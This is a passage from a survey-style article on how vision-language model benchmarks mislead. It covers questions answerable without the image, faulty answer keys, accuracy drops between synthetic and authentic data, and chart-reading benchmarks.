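An obvious remedy is to drop every question that any of the models tested answers without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this with the three models above, which removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose slightly, from 68.0% to 68.2%, putting it ahead of GPT-5.1.

If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, so that 75% is not an estimate of how many questions are faulty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of questions, a figure that is easy to misread for the same reason.

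The procedure also biases the remaining questions against the models that did the filtering. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter had left only questions that GPT-5.1 answered incorrectly from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part.

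#### Damaging the image

A model that fails without the image may still need very little of the image's visual data. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph. Without the photograph, the accuracy of all seven fell to near chance. But when the researchers discarded three quarters of the visual data passed to the language part of two of the models, accuracy fell by only about 3%.

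They also blacked out the object itself in photographs that contained it. Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the object was present in 96% of cases with the original photographs and 90% with the blacked-out ones. The black patch kept the object's outline, which is itself a clue, but the figure was still 74% when a black rectangle covered the outline too. The rest of the scene was apparently enough to suggest the object, as a baseball field suggests a baseball glove. Because this shortcut uses visual information, deleting the whole image cannot expose it.

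### Changing the answer options

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) applied a series of such tests to medical benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, JAMA and NEJM, pair a short patient description with one or more images. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA and from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM, so its similar original scores depended on the images to quite different degrees.

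The researchers then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the better response.

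To find out where the extra accuracy came from, they first shuffled the options. If a model has learned that the answer is often in a certain position, or remembers its letter, shuffling should lower its score. GPT-5's text-only score fell from 66 correct answers to 56, and o4-mini's did not change. A difference of ten answers is weak evidence on such a small test. With the images present, GPT-5 did slightly better after the shuffle. On Piercy and colleagues' six video benchmarks, shuffling never changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's score by more than 1.3 points. If a score does not change after shuffling, it does not depend on the position of the answer, but the wording of the options may still contain clues.

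In a more revealing test, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options one at a time with options from unrelated questions. With the images, the task became easier, and GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9% once all four were replaced. Without the images, its score fell steadily to 20.0%, which is chance. GPT-5 had therefore been using the original set of options to answer without the images, perhaps because the right answer resembled the wrong ones, as in the X-ray example. It may also have remembered some answers. When the question is just "What is the diagnosis?", the options are the only text that identifies the case, so replacing them would also remove the cue for a remembered answer.

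Researchers can also remove the answer options. On LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 84.1% with options. When it had to write its own answers, one language model acting as judge marked 63.8% of them correct and another marked 56.0%, so the size of the drop depends partly on the grader.

Piercy and colleagues also tested when the answer options help. They recorded AI agents searching videos without the options, then revealed the options at the final step. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy was within 3.4 points of what the agents scored when they had the options from the start. The options mostly helped the agents choose an answer and made little difference to how well they searched.

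If a grader judges a long description by its overall resemblance to a reference, a fluent text that gives the wrong number of people can score well. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Tsinghua and the company StepFun, instead checks descriptions against a list of individual facts. According to a news report, 科技行者's *霍普金斯大学与StepFun联手，打造能真正"看懂"图片的AI评估标准* (2026), a description scores zero if it misses any of the basic facts about its image. Seed-2.0-Lite, the best of 25 models, got 95.6% of those facts right, but got all of them right for only about 83% of the images.

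### Supplying one image of several

In *ASTERISM* (November 2026), Cho, Lee and colleagues audited 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 benchmarks. They first removed 545 questions that four open models all answered from a single image, whatever the order of the options. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then independently answered each remaining question twice, once from the text alone and once with all the images. Each model compared its answers with the key and named a single image that was sufficient, if there was one. A person settled disagreements.

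One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. In MaRVL, where the task is to judge a statement about a pair of images, the combined share was 55.8%. A further 8.6% were ambiguous, unanswerable, wrongly labelled or scored, or duplicates. These classifications involve some judgement. On a sample of 1,000 questions, human reviewers agreed with the audit 82.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

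To see whether models can profit from such questions, Cho and colleagues replaced all the images but one with plain grey, leaving the prompt and layout unchanged. Their measure is the share of the benefit of the images that a single image provides:

(accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

The audit had removed questions that could be answered from one image or the text alone. Across 23 open models, one image gave a median of 78% of the accuracy gained from seeing all the images on those questions, compared with 18% on the questions the audit kept. If a model scored 30% with no images and 60% with all of them, it would score about 53% with one image on the removed questions and about 35% on the kept ones.

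A high share shows that a model can do well on the questions by looking at one image, but not that a model given all the images uses only one. To test this, Cho and colleagues examined wrong answers to questions that need several images. In three models, 75–85% of the wrong answers matched an answer the same model had given when shown only one image. Picking a wrong option at random would have produced a match in 46–53% of cases. The models seem to rely on one image even when doing so leads to a wrong answer.

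The resulting benchmark, ASTERISM, has 18,696 questions, including 1,406 that Claude Fable 5 rewrote so that each option combines evidence from different images. On a subset of 400 hard questions, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.9%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 62.8%. Cho and colleagues chose those 400 because open models did worst on them, so the scores are not typical of multi-image questions.

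### Training a model on the test's text

Withholding the image shows which questions a model can already answer from the text. To find out what more a model could learn to answer this way, Brown and colleagues divided a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a language model on the text and correct answers of four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until every part had served as the test, and measured how much the model improved compared with before training.

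The language model, Qwen2-7B, improved from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench. Both benchmarks generate their questions from templates, and the model could learn, for example, that dishwashers are nearly all the same size. It did not improve on MMMU, even though GPT-4o answers 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. GPT-4o's success probably comes from general knowledge rather than patterns in the test.

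The method also finds weaknesses that withholding the image misses. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

A large improvement proves that the patterns exist, but the trained model has seen answers that an ordinary model wouldn't have. A small improvement doesn't prove that they are absent, because a stronger model might find more. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic experiment. They trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions about other scenes, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. Because the two gains were so close, the first is weak evidence that the model's spatial understanding greatly improved.

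In a more extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, the model outperformed every frontier multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Beating radiologists on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can read X-rays, although the result doesn't show that the frontier models used the same cues as the text-only model.

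Benchmark designers can remove the most predictable questions. When Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions this way, the trained video model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the videos and from 57.1% to 48.7% with them. The gap between the two scores, which measures the videos' contribution, grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points.

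### When prior knowledge is legitimate

People also use background knowledge when they look at things. A doctor reads a scan with the patient's history in mind, and someone judging a refrigerator's height from a photograph relies partly on having seen other refrigerators. On this view, a model that answers most JAMA questions from the case description is doing part of a doctor's job well. Brown and colleagues allow for this, since their method only flags questions and the designer may decide to accept the bias.

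The argument works for knowledge that holds outside the test. Refrigerators are about the same height in most kitchens, but there is no reason to expect two of everything in rooms outside VSI-Bench. What people want to conclude from the score also matters. A high MMMU score is good evidence that a model can answer university-level questions but weaker evidence that it can read the diagrams.

A model should answer from the image even when it contradicts what is usually true. Li and colleagues report that earlier models often answered "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana in an image, an error that a test with only yellow bananas would not catch. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object in each question with an unrelated one. Six models still answered that the original object was present in 27–63% of cases. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions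 with images that supported a different option, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read, and GPT-5 still chose the newly correct option about half the time.

The comparison with people fails when there is no image, because a doctor relying on experience would at least notice that a scan was missing. Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models 200 questions about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose nonexistent scans, Gemini 3 Pro often reported serious conditions, including some that need immediate treatment.

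### Wrong answer keys

Unlike shortcuts, which raise scores, mistakes in the answer key usually lower them. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong key. A flawless model scores 90%. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly earns 720 points on the 900 sound questions. It misses about 20 of the other 100, and if these errors are random, about seven will match the wrong key. It therefore scores 72.7%, which reduces the gap between the two models from 20 points to 17.3. Wrong keys lower the ceiling and narrow the differences between the best models.

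Piercy and colleagues had people re-annotate LVBench, which changed 20.5% of its answer keys. If all the new keys are right, a flawless model would score only 79.5% against the old ones, yet Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 84.1% against them. It must therefore have agreed with the old key on more than a fifth of the questions whose keys changed. Some old answers may be defensible, and the re-annotation also rewrote some questions and options. The model may also make the same mistakes as the original annotators, or have seen the old answers in training. The share of changed keys therefore gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling, but a score above that estimate is a reason to check for contamination.

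Correcting answer keys doesn't always change scores much. *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark about fire and smoke, found errors in 12.9% of the 2,800 questions checked by hand. Models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on the corrected questions than on the full benchmark, and remained well below human performance. The two sets contain different questions, so the corrections don't account for all of that difference.

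Errors also spread when researchers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found annotation errors in benchmarks derived from ImageNet at 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate in ImageNet itself.

Tests built from real images are especially prone to faulty questions, because people have to label whatever the camera recorded. *DatBench* discarded up to 42% of the questions in one set of real driving scenes because the labels were wrong or ambiguous, or the image was too poor for even a person to recognise the object. Synthetic tests largely avoid such errors because software supplies the answers. When a model scores lower on real photographs than on generated images, part of the gap may therefore arise because faulty questions limit the highest score it can reach.

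## Why accuracy changes when the data become authentic

Faulty answer keys can lower scores on real photographs, but a model may also score lower on authentic data when every key is correct. Authentic data may contain more of the types of items the model tends to get wrong, or the model may do worse on items of the same type. For example, blur and bad lighting can make a simple question harder to answer even when its wording stays the same.

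### Separating the two causes

Suppose that a synthetic test and an authentic one contain the same types of item. For each type, let *p* be its share of the synthetic test and *q* its share of the authentic one. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on synthetic items of that type and *b* its accuracy on authentic ones. The model then scores Σ*pa* on the synthetic test and Σ*qb* on the authentic test, where Σ means adding up over all types. The gap splits exactly into two sums:

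Σ*pa* − Σ*qb* = Σ(*p* − *q*)*a* + Σ*q*(*a* − *b*)

The first sum is the effect of the different mix of items, and the second is the effect of worse performance on items of the same type. Here is an invented example with two types:

| Item type | Share of synthetic test (p) | Share of authentic test (q) | Accuracy, synthetic (a) | Accuracy, authentic (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 40% | 95% | 93% |
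| Hard | 10% | 60% | 50% | 35% |

The model scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5% on the synthetic test and 0.4 × 93 + 0.6 × 35 = 58.2% on the authentic one, a drop of 32.3 points. The larger share of hard items accounts for 0.5 × 95 − 0.5 × 50 = 22.5 points, and lower accuracy on both easier and hard items accounts for the other 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 15 = 9.8. The model would therefore have shown more than two thirds of the drop on a synthetic test with 60% hard items.

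The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the accuracies change first and the mix second, worse performance accounts for only 3.3 points and the mix for 29.0. The first figure is small because the model loses the most accuracy on hard items, which are rare in the synthetic test and common in the authentic one.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead compares performance on a shared mix, which favours item types that are common in both sets. It weights each type in proportion to *pq*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are the type's shares of the two sets. In the example, the shared mix is 76% easy and 24% hard. Worse performance on the same item types accounts for 5.1 points of the drop in accuracy, the move from the synthetic mix to the shared one for 6.1, and the move from the shared mix to the authentic one for 21.1.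 The change in mix is the main cause of the drop under either method.

Cai and colleagues' approach also helps with items that appear only in the authentic data. If the synthetic receipts have no handwriting, *p* is zero for handwritten receipts and *a* does not exist, so the two-part formula doesn't work. Their last term, the step from the shared mix to the new one, includes the losses on such items. Its size still depends on how one defines the shared mix.

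The choice of types also matters. If the hard items in the example included both small print and crossed-out print, and the authentic test had more crossed-out print, some of the apparent loss of performance would come from the different mix of items.

The two causes call for different remedies. Cai and colleagues describe a model, trained on data from West Virginia, that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. If the only difference is that Maryland has more people from groups that are hard to predict, giving those groups more weight in training may help. If people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of being employed in the two states, the developers probably need new data from Maryland. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites research that found this second kind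 of change, called concept shift, to be the main cause of lost performance in a wide range of cases.

### The rebuilt ImageNet tests

In the best-known case from image recognition, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Researchers had used the original tests for almost ten years and may have gradually tuned their models to those particular images.

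Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test with photographs from the same website as the original, Flickr, and from a similar period. They also followed the original selection method, showing online workers grids of 48 candidate images and asking them to select those that contained a given object. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on a new CIFAR-10 test. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Both ImageNet tests consist of real photographs, so synthetic data did not cause this drop.

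In a follow-up experiment, Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of candidate images. They chose images by selection frequency, the share of workers who had picked an image as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when they tried to match its selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower when they required a frequency of at least 70%, and 2.1 points higher when they took the images with the highest frequencies. They had checked the labels by hand in all three sets, so the 14-point range comes from the choice of images.

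The first of these sets was supposed to be as hard as the original, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it was harder. About ten workers per image were too few to measure selection frequency precisely, so some unclear photographs got high selection frequencies by luck. They compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times, after which a few will have landed heads every time and will look rigged. The Flickr pool probably contained more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, so more of them would have entered the new set this way.

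With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that correcting for this difference leaves only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points lost unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from the mix of images, even though Recht and colleagues had tried hard to keep the mix constant.

Images that are hard for models need not be hard for people. In an initial check on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues compared human accuracy on the old and new images that were hardest for models and found no significant difference.

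### What generators leave out

A generator can produce only what its programmers specify. CLEVR has only three shapes, and FigureQA's fifteen question templates contain no spelling mistakes or vague phrases like "that dip near the end". CLEVR's software also rejects ambiguous questions, which real users ask without noticing. Irregular layouts are rare in synthetic data because a script that places every title and label by rule will not produce a page with a correction squeezed into the margin.

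Small and hidden objects cause a different problem. A generator takes its answers from a list of the objects in the scene, which includes a ball even if a box completely hides it. The designer has to keep such objects visible or accept some answers that nobody could get from the image. In a photograph of a real kitchen, objects can be small or hidden.

Even common objects can be hard for models to recognise in unusual circumstances. For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for objects that have little to do with the main subject of the picture and objects with an unusual shape or appearance. They argue that models learn less about such objects because training concentrates on the main subject. For instance, the caption of a wedding photograph is unlikely to mention a fire extinguisher in the corner.

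Lin and colleagues found examples using models that score how well a text matches an image. Objects that all of these models handled badly formed a hard set, and objects that only some handled badly formed an easier one. People then checked the selection. Ten vision-language models did notably worse on the resulting 40,000 yes-or-no questions than on ordinary ones. Part of this drop was to be expected, because the questions were chosen from cases that similar models had handled badly. The benchmark can therefore help estimate *b*, the accuracy on unusual items, but not *q*, how often such items occur in ordinary use.

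### Changing position, size and surroundings

A generator can also add variation that other tests lack. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) created images that vary the position, size, orientation or background of an object or arrow. They asked 21 models to identify the object from 90 categories or the arrow's direction from eight. Random guessing would score about 1% on objects and 12.5% on arrows.

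When positions varied, GPT-4o did best, scoring 31.5% on objects and 78.2% on arrows. Seventeen of the other models scored below 10% on objects. Accuracy fell as objects shrank, then levelled off at its lowest once an object filled about 1% of the image. The models' answers also changed with the background, which suggests that they sometimes inferred the object from its surroundings.

Models tended to do better near the edges of the image than in the middle, but by varying amounts. On arrows, Qwen2-VL scored 44.1% in the outer areas and 39.4% in the middle. On objects, LLaVA 1.6 scored essentially the same in both, at 1.95% and 1.94%.

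Fan and colleagues also give each model a robustness score, which mainly measures how consistent its results are across the variations. This score can be misleading on its own. Phi3-Vision scored 96.8 for robustness to changes in position but recognised only 1.5% of the objects, so it was mostly wrong regardless of position. The models are old, so their accuracies are a poor guide to what frontier models can do.

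The study is more useful for showing where visual information can get lost. In many multimodal models, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a projector converts these into a form the language model can use. Fan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise objects from the features before and after this conversion. Accuracy fell from 44.2% to 3.2% for LLaVA 1.5 but rose from 44.6% to 65.9% for Qwen2-VL. They attribute the rise to Qwen2-VL's vision encoder, which was trained together with its language model. A model can thus fail on a familiar object in an unfamiliar position even though its vision encoder captured enough information to identify it.

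### Training on similar synthetic data

When training data come from the same generator as a test, or from a similar one, the training and test items share the same kinds of objects, range of sizes, fonts and question phrasing. A model can learn these regularities along with the skill being tested, or instead of it, as the video model that Brown and colleagues trained on VSI-Bench's templates seems to have done.

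Such training usually raises *a* more than *b*. Suppose the model in the earlier example trains on more output from the generator. Its accuracy on synthetic items rises to 99% for easy ones and 80% for hard ones, but on authentic items it rises only to 94% and 40%. The synthetic score is now 97.1% and the authentic score 61.6%, so the gap has grown from 32.3 to 35.5 points. Worse performance on items of the same type now accounts for 26 of those points. The training raised the authentic score by about 3 points, half as much as it raised the synthetic score.

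Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of the data they had generated and tested it on the rest. The model got better at giving the coordinates of a point but remained poor at tracing a path, and it did not become more robust to changes in position or orientation. Training on a more varied general dataset brought only limited improvement.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture of these models. The results for Qwen2-VL give this some support, but the training experiments are weaker evidence. They suspect that the varied dataset was too small, because covering every combination of position, size, orientation and background would take far more images.

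### When the order of models stays the same

If authentic data lower every model's score in a similar way, a synthetic test can still identify the best model. Recht and colleagues found few changes in the order of models on their rebuilt tests. The best of the 65 ImageNet models fell to third place, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet, a famous early model, stayed 64th. A straight line fitted the ImageNet scores closely:

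new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scores 70% on the original test should score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should score 68.6%. Each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. If years of work on the same test had mostly tuned models to its particular images, later gains should have carried over less to the new test.

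Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, but don't claim it is the true explanation. As in the simpler version of item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's skill, *s*, minus the photograph's difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, average accuracy is Φ((*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1)), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a percentage. Converting accuracies back into positions on the bell curve, called the probit scale, puts the scores on any two tests on a straight line.

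Suppose *σ* is 1 on both tests and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 1. A model with a skill of 2 falls from 92% to 76%, and one with a skill of 1 falls from 76% to 50%. The weaker model loses more, but their ranking stays the same. This assumes that photographs have the same difficulty for every model. If a change of setting hurts some models much more than others of equal skill, the linear relationship no longer holds.

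Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern much more widely. They tested over 3,000 trained models on data like their training data and on data that differed in some way. In the table below, R² is the share of the variation in scores on the differing data, on the probit scale, that a straight line accounts for.

| Training data | Second test | R² | Models |
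|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Rendered objects with altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photographs (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

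The rendered-objects row is the only one in the table in which both tests are synthetic. Its high R² shows that models can keep the same ranking when the rendering changes, but not that they keep it when the images change from renderings to photographs.

### When the order changes

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the pattern. Models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital. The hospitals had prepared and photographed their tissue differently. Adding random noise to images also weakened the pattern.

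Sometimes models that score higher on the first test do worse on the second. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen. If cows usually stand on grass in one set of images and on sand in another, a model that relies on the background will gain accuracy on the first set and lose it on the second. In the paper's experiments on the tissue images, longer training often improved accuracy on the familiar hospitals and reduced it on the new one. Similar reversals occurred in four of five other datasets.

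Earlier studies may have missed this because they mostly compared fully trained models. The reversal disappeared from Teney and colleagues' own results when they removed the partly trained models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) add in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also cause a reversal.

An average can also hide a reversal, in which models that are more accurate on familiar images tend to be less accurate on some of the new ones. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied wildlife photographs from a new location. The correlation between models' accuracy on familiar images and on all the new photographs was 0.89. It was −0.77 on a selected group of up to 1,000 new photographs, about 16% of the total. Many photographs in this group showed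 partly hidden animals or came from an infrared camera. In a set of chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a selected group that made up 77% of the images.

Salaudeen and colleagues used a program to search for such groups, which partly explains why the negative correlations are so strong. Chance alone is unlikely to explain them, because the researchers also checked the groups on models not used in the search, and random groups kept a positive correlation. The groups varied in size, and in a collection of sketches, the largest one with a clear reversal covered only 6% of the images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that most leading tests produce a straight line because they never include a change that makes a shortcut harmful.

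### Evidence from vision-language models

All these studies used models with a known training set. Lin and colleagues note that most developers of vision-language models do not release their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell which images count as familiar. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to predict which models will stay accurate on authentic data.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eight video models on three benchmarks. When two models' accuracy on familiar data differed by no more than 1%, the one whose reasoning was better grounded in the video lost 4–7% less accuracy on unfamiliar data. The correlation between grounding and retained accuracy was 0.83 across 24 results, which are not independent because they come from only eight models.

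In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) found a case in which models' accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted their accuracy on another. They asked 18 open models whether objects were present in an image. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. Half of the suggested objects were absent. The models' ranking by errors on random objects had a correlation of −0.15 with their ranking by false reports of suggested objects that were absent.

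This can cause a **rank reversal**, in which model A beats model B on one test but loses to it on another that is meant to measure the same skill. Suppose A gets 5% of ordinary questions and 40% of misleading ones wrong, while B gets 10% and 20% wrong. A is more accurate overall if fewer than 20% of the questions are misleading, and B is more accurate if more are. In terms of the two-part formula, a different mix of questions is enough to reverse the order, even if each model's accuracy on each type stays the same.

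Mohammad and Younis used this idea to choose models for new sets of images. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked models whether the object was there. To isolate the effect of the misleading scene, they subtracted the error rate on questions about unrelated absent objects in the same edited photograph. They then estimated the share of misleading questions in the new set, calibrated with 650 to 1,200 labelled examples, and picked the model with the lowest predicted error.

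Mohammad and Younis tested the method on new images from two large photograph collections, OpenImages and Objects365, using question sets in which 80% of the questions were misleading. The model with the fewest errors on the original questions got 30.4% wrong, while the models chosen by the new method got 18.8% wrong. On a third collection, COCO, the method made almost no difference, with error rates of 6.6% and 6.4%, although they had predicted an improvement. Nearly all the models answered COCO's misleading questions correctly, so the share of misleading questions had little effect on which model was best.

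## Reading charts: from generated plots to professional figures

Researchers first tested chart reading with generated plots, then with charts from the web and research papers, and most recently with the specialised figures that doctors, engineers and traders use at work. The charts became more authentic with each step, but the questions and grading also changed. Most of the well-known drops in score therefore come from comparing benchmarks that differ in more than their charts.

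### Generated plots

The best model of 2017 scored 72.4% on FigureQA. Two later benchmarks, DVQA (2018) and PlotQA (2020), also used generated charts and question templates. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes PlotQA as a move to richer chart types and stronger numerical reasoning.

*Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests isolated operations such as finding a value, comparing values and doing arithmetic. That makes errors easier to locate. If a model can find two values on a plot but cannot give their difference, its problem is arithmetic, not reading. The drawback is limited variety. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) counts PlotQA as a single source of charts with a narrow range of topics.

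### Charts from the web and from research papers

ChartQA (2022) switched to real bar, line and pie charts. It has about 9,600 human-written questions and 23,100 that a program generated from written summaries of the charts, according to LLM Stats' *ChartQA* page. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, still tops the LLM Stats list with 90.5%. Developers have apparently lost interest in reporting newer results, since Garre and colleagues put frontier models at about the same level.

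ChartQA uses authentic charts but is still not hard. Masry and colleagues point out that its images come from only four sources and usually have numbers printed on the bars or lines. If "47" appears above a bar, a model can copy the number without judging the bar's height.

CharXiv (2024) asks five questions about each of 2,323 figures from research papers. Four are descriptive and one requires reasoning, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. A language model grades the answers. Only 28% of the models in the lab's records correctly identified which subplot in the bottom row of a set of histograms has the bar with the highest density value. GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the descriptive questions and 47.1% on the reasoning ones. Both kinds of question are about the same figures, so the images cannot explain the 37-point difference.

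ChartMuseum (2025) separates the skills involved further, dividing its 1,162 handwritten questions about 928 real charts into four types: questions that can be answered from the chart's text, from its visual features, from either, or only from both together. At release, the best model scored about 63% overall, although models already scored about 90% on the textual questions. Models did worst on the visual questions, but people scored 98.2% on them and 93% overall, according to the ChartMuseum leaderboard.

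ChartQAPro (2025) has 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts, a third of which are dashboards or infographics. Some questions are part of a conversation, some require the model to judge a claim or make a forecast, and some can't be answered from the chart. The table shows how scores on the newer benchmarks have risen.

| Benchmark | Charts | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | Figures from research papers | 47.1% on reasoning questions (GPT-4o) | 93% (July 2026) |
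| ChartMuseum | Real charts from the web | About 63% | 86% (July 2026) |
| ChartQAPro | Charts, dashboards and infographics | 55.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 72% (July 2026) |
| Chartography | Professional figures | 45.0% (July 2026) | 73.4% (November 2026) |

The CharXiv scores are not strictly comparable, because the 93% is a single score for the benchmark and is not labeled as a score on reasoning questions.

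#### Why Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 35 points

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA but only 55.8% on ChartQAPro. The use of authentic charts cannot fully explain the drop, because ChartQA used them too. The two benchmarks differ in the kinds of charts and questions they contain.

Masry and colleagues measured how varied each benchmark's images are by converting every image into numerical features and averaging the distance between pairs. The average distance was 0.53 for ChartQAPro, compared with 0.26 for ChartQA and 0.27 for CharXiv. ChartQAPro's charts are much more varied by this measure, but it does not show how much of the drop in scores the variety caused.

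The questions are also deliberately harder. Annotators wrote examples, had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude generate more, and discarded questions that only required looking up a value. The annotators initially agreed on only 66.2% of the answers and had to discuss the rest. A model that reads a chart perfectly could still disagree with the answer key on a question about a hypothetical future price.

Masry and colleagues also conclude that open models, which seemed to have caught up on ChartQA, still lag far behind, since the best of them scored only 37.2% on ChartQAPro. This comparison is shaky because some of the apparent reversal may be due to model size. The open model that scored 89.5% on ChartQA has 72 billion parameters, according to LLM Stats, but the largest general-purpose open model they tested on ChartQAPro has 11 billion.

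### Removing the printed numbers

Researchers can test how much models depend on printed numbers by deleting them from charts. ChartBench, a benchmark of programmatically drawn charts, reports a large loss of accuracy when the numbers are removed, which Garre and colleagues take as a sign that models rely on labels more than on visual estimation. If a bar loses its "47" label, for example, a model has to follow the top of the bar across to the axis and judge that it lies about seven tenths of the way from 40 to 50. If the chart and question otherwise stay the same, only the missing label can explain the loss.

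This also means that a synthetic chart without labels can be a stricter test of vision than an authentic chart with them.

*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRBench, a benchmark of charts without printed values. It has 2,101 questions about synthetic charts and 352 about real ones from sites such as Statista and Our World in Data. Some charts combine types, such as bars with a line. Every answer is a number, counted as correct if it is within 2% of the reference. Three chart types appear in both sets, so one can compare results on synthetic and real bar charts, for example, under the same grading rule.

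| Accuracy, synthetic → real | Bar charts | Line charts | Combined charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% → 80.4% | 93.7% → 65.2% | 77.3% → 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.1% → 63.4% | 86.4% → 60.9% | 71.0% → 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% → 53.6% | 71.2% → 47.0% | 55.5% → 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% → 15.2% | 25.2% → 27.0% | 19.9% → 16.8% |
| ChartInstruct-7B | 35.5% → 51.8% | 16.6% → 45.2% | 18.9% → 18.4% |

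Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost an average of 23 points on the real charts, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 20, and people lost 21. The real charts, or the questions about them, were harder for everyone, so the drops aren't evidence of a weakness specific to these two models.

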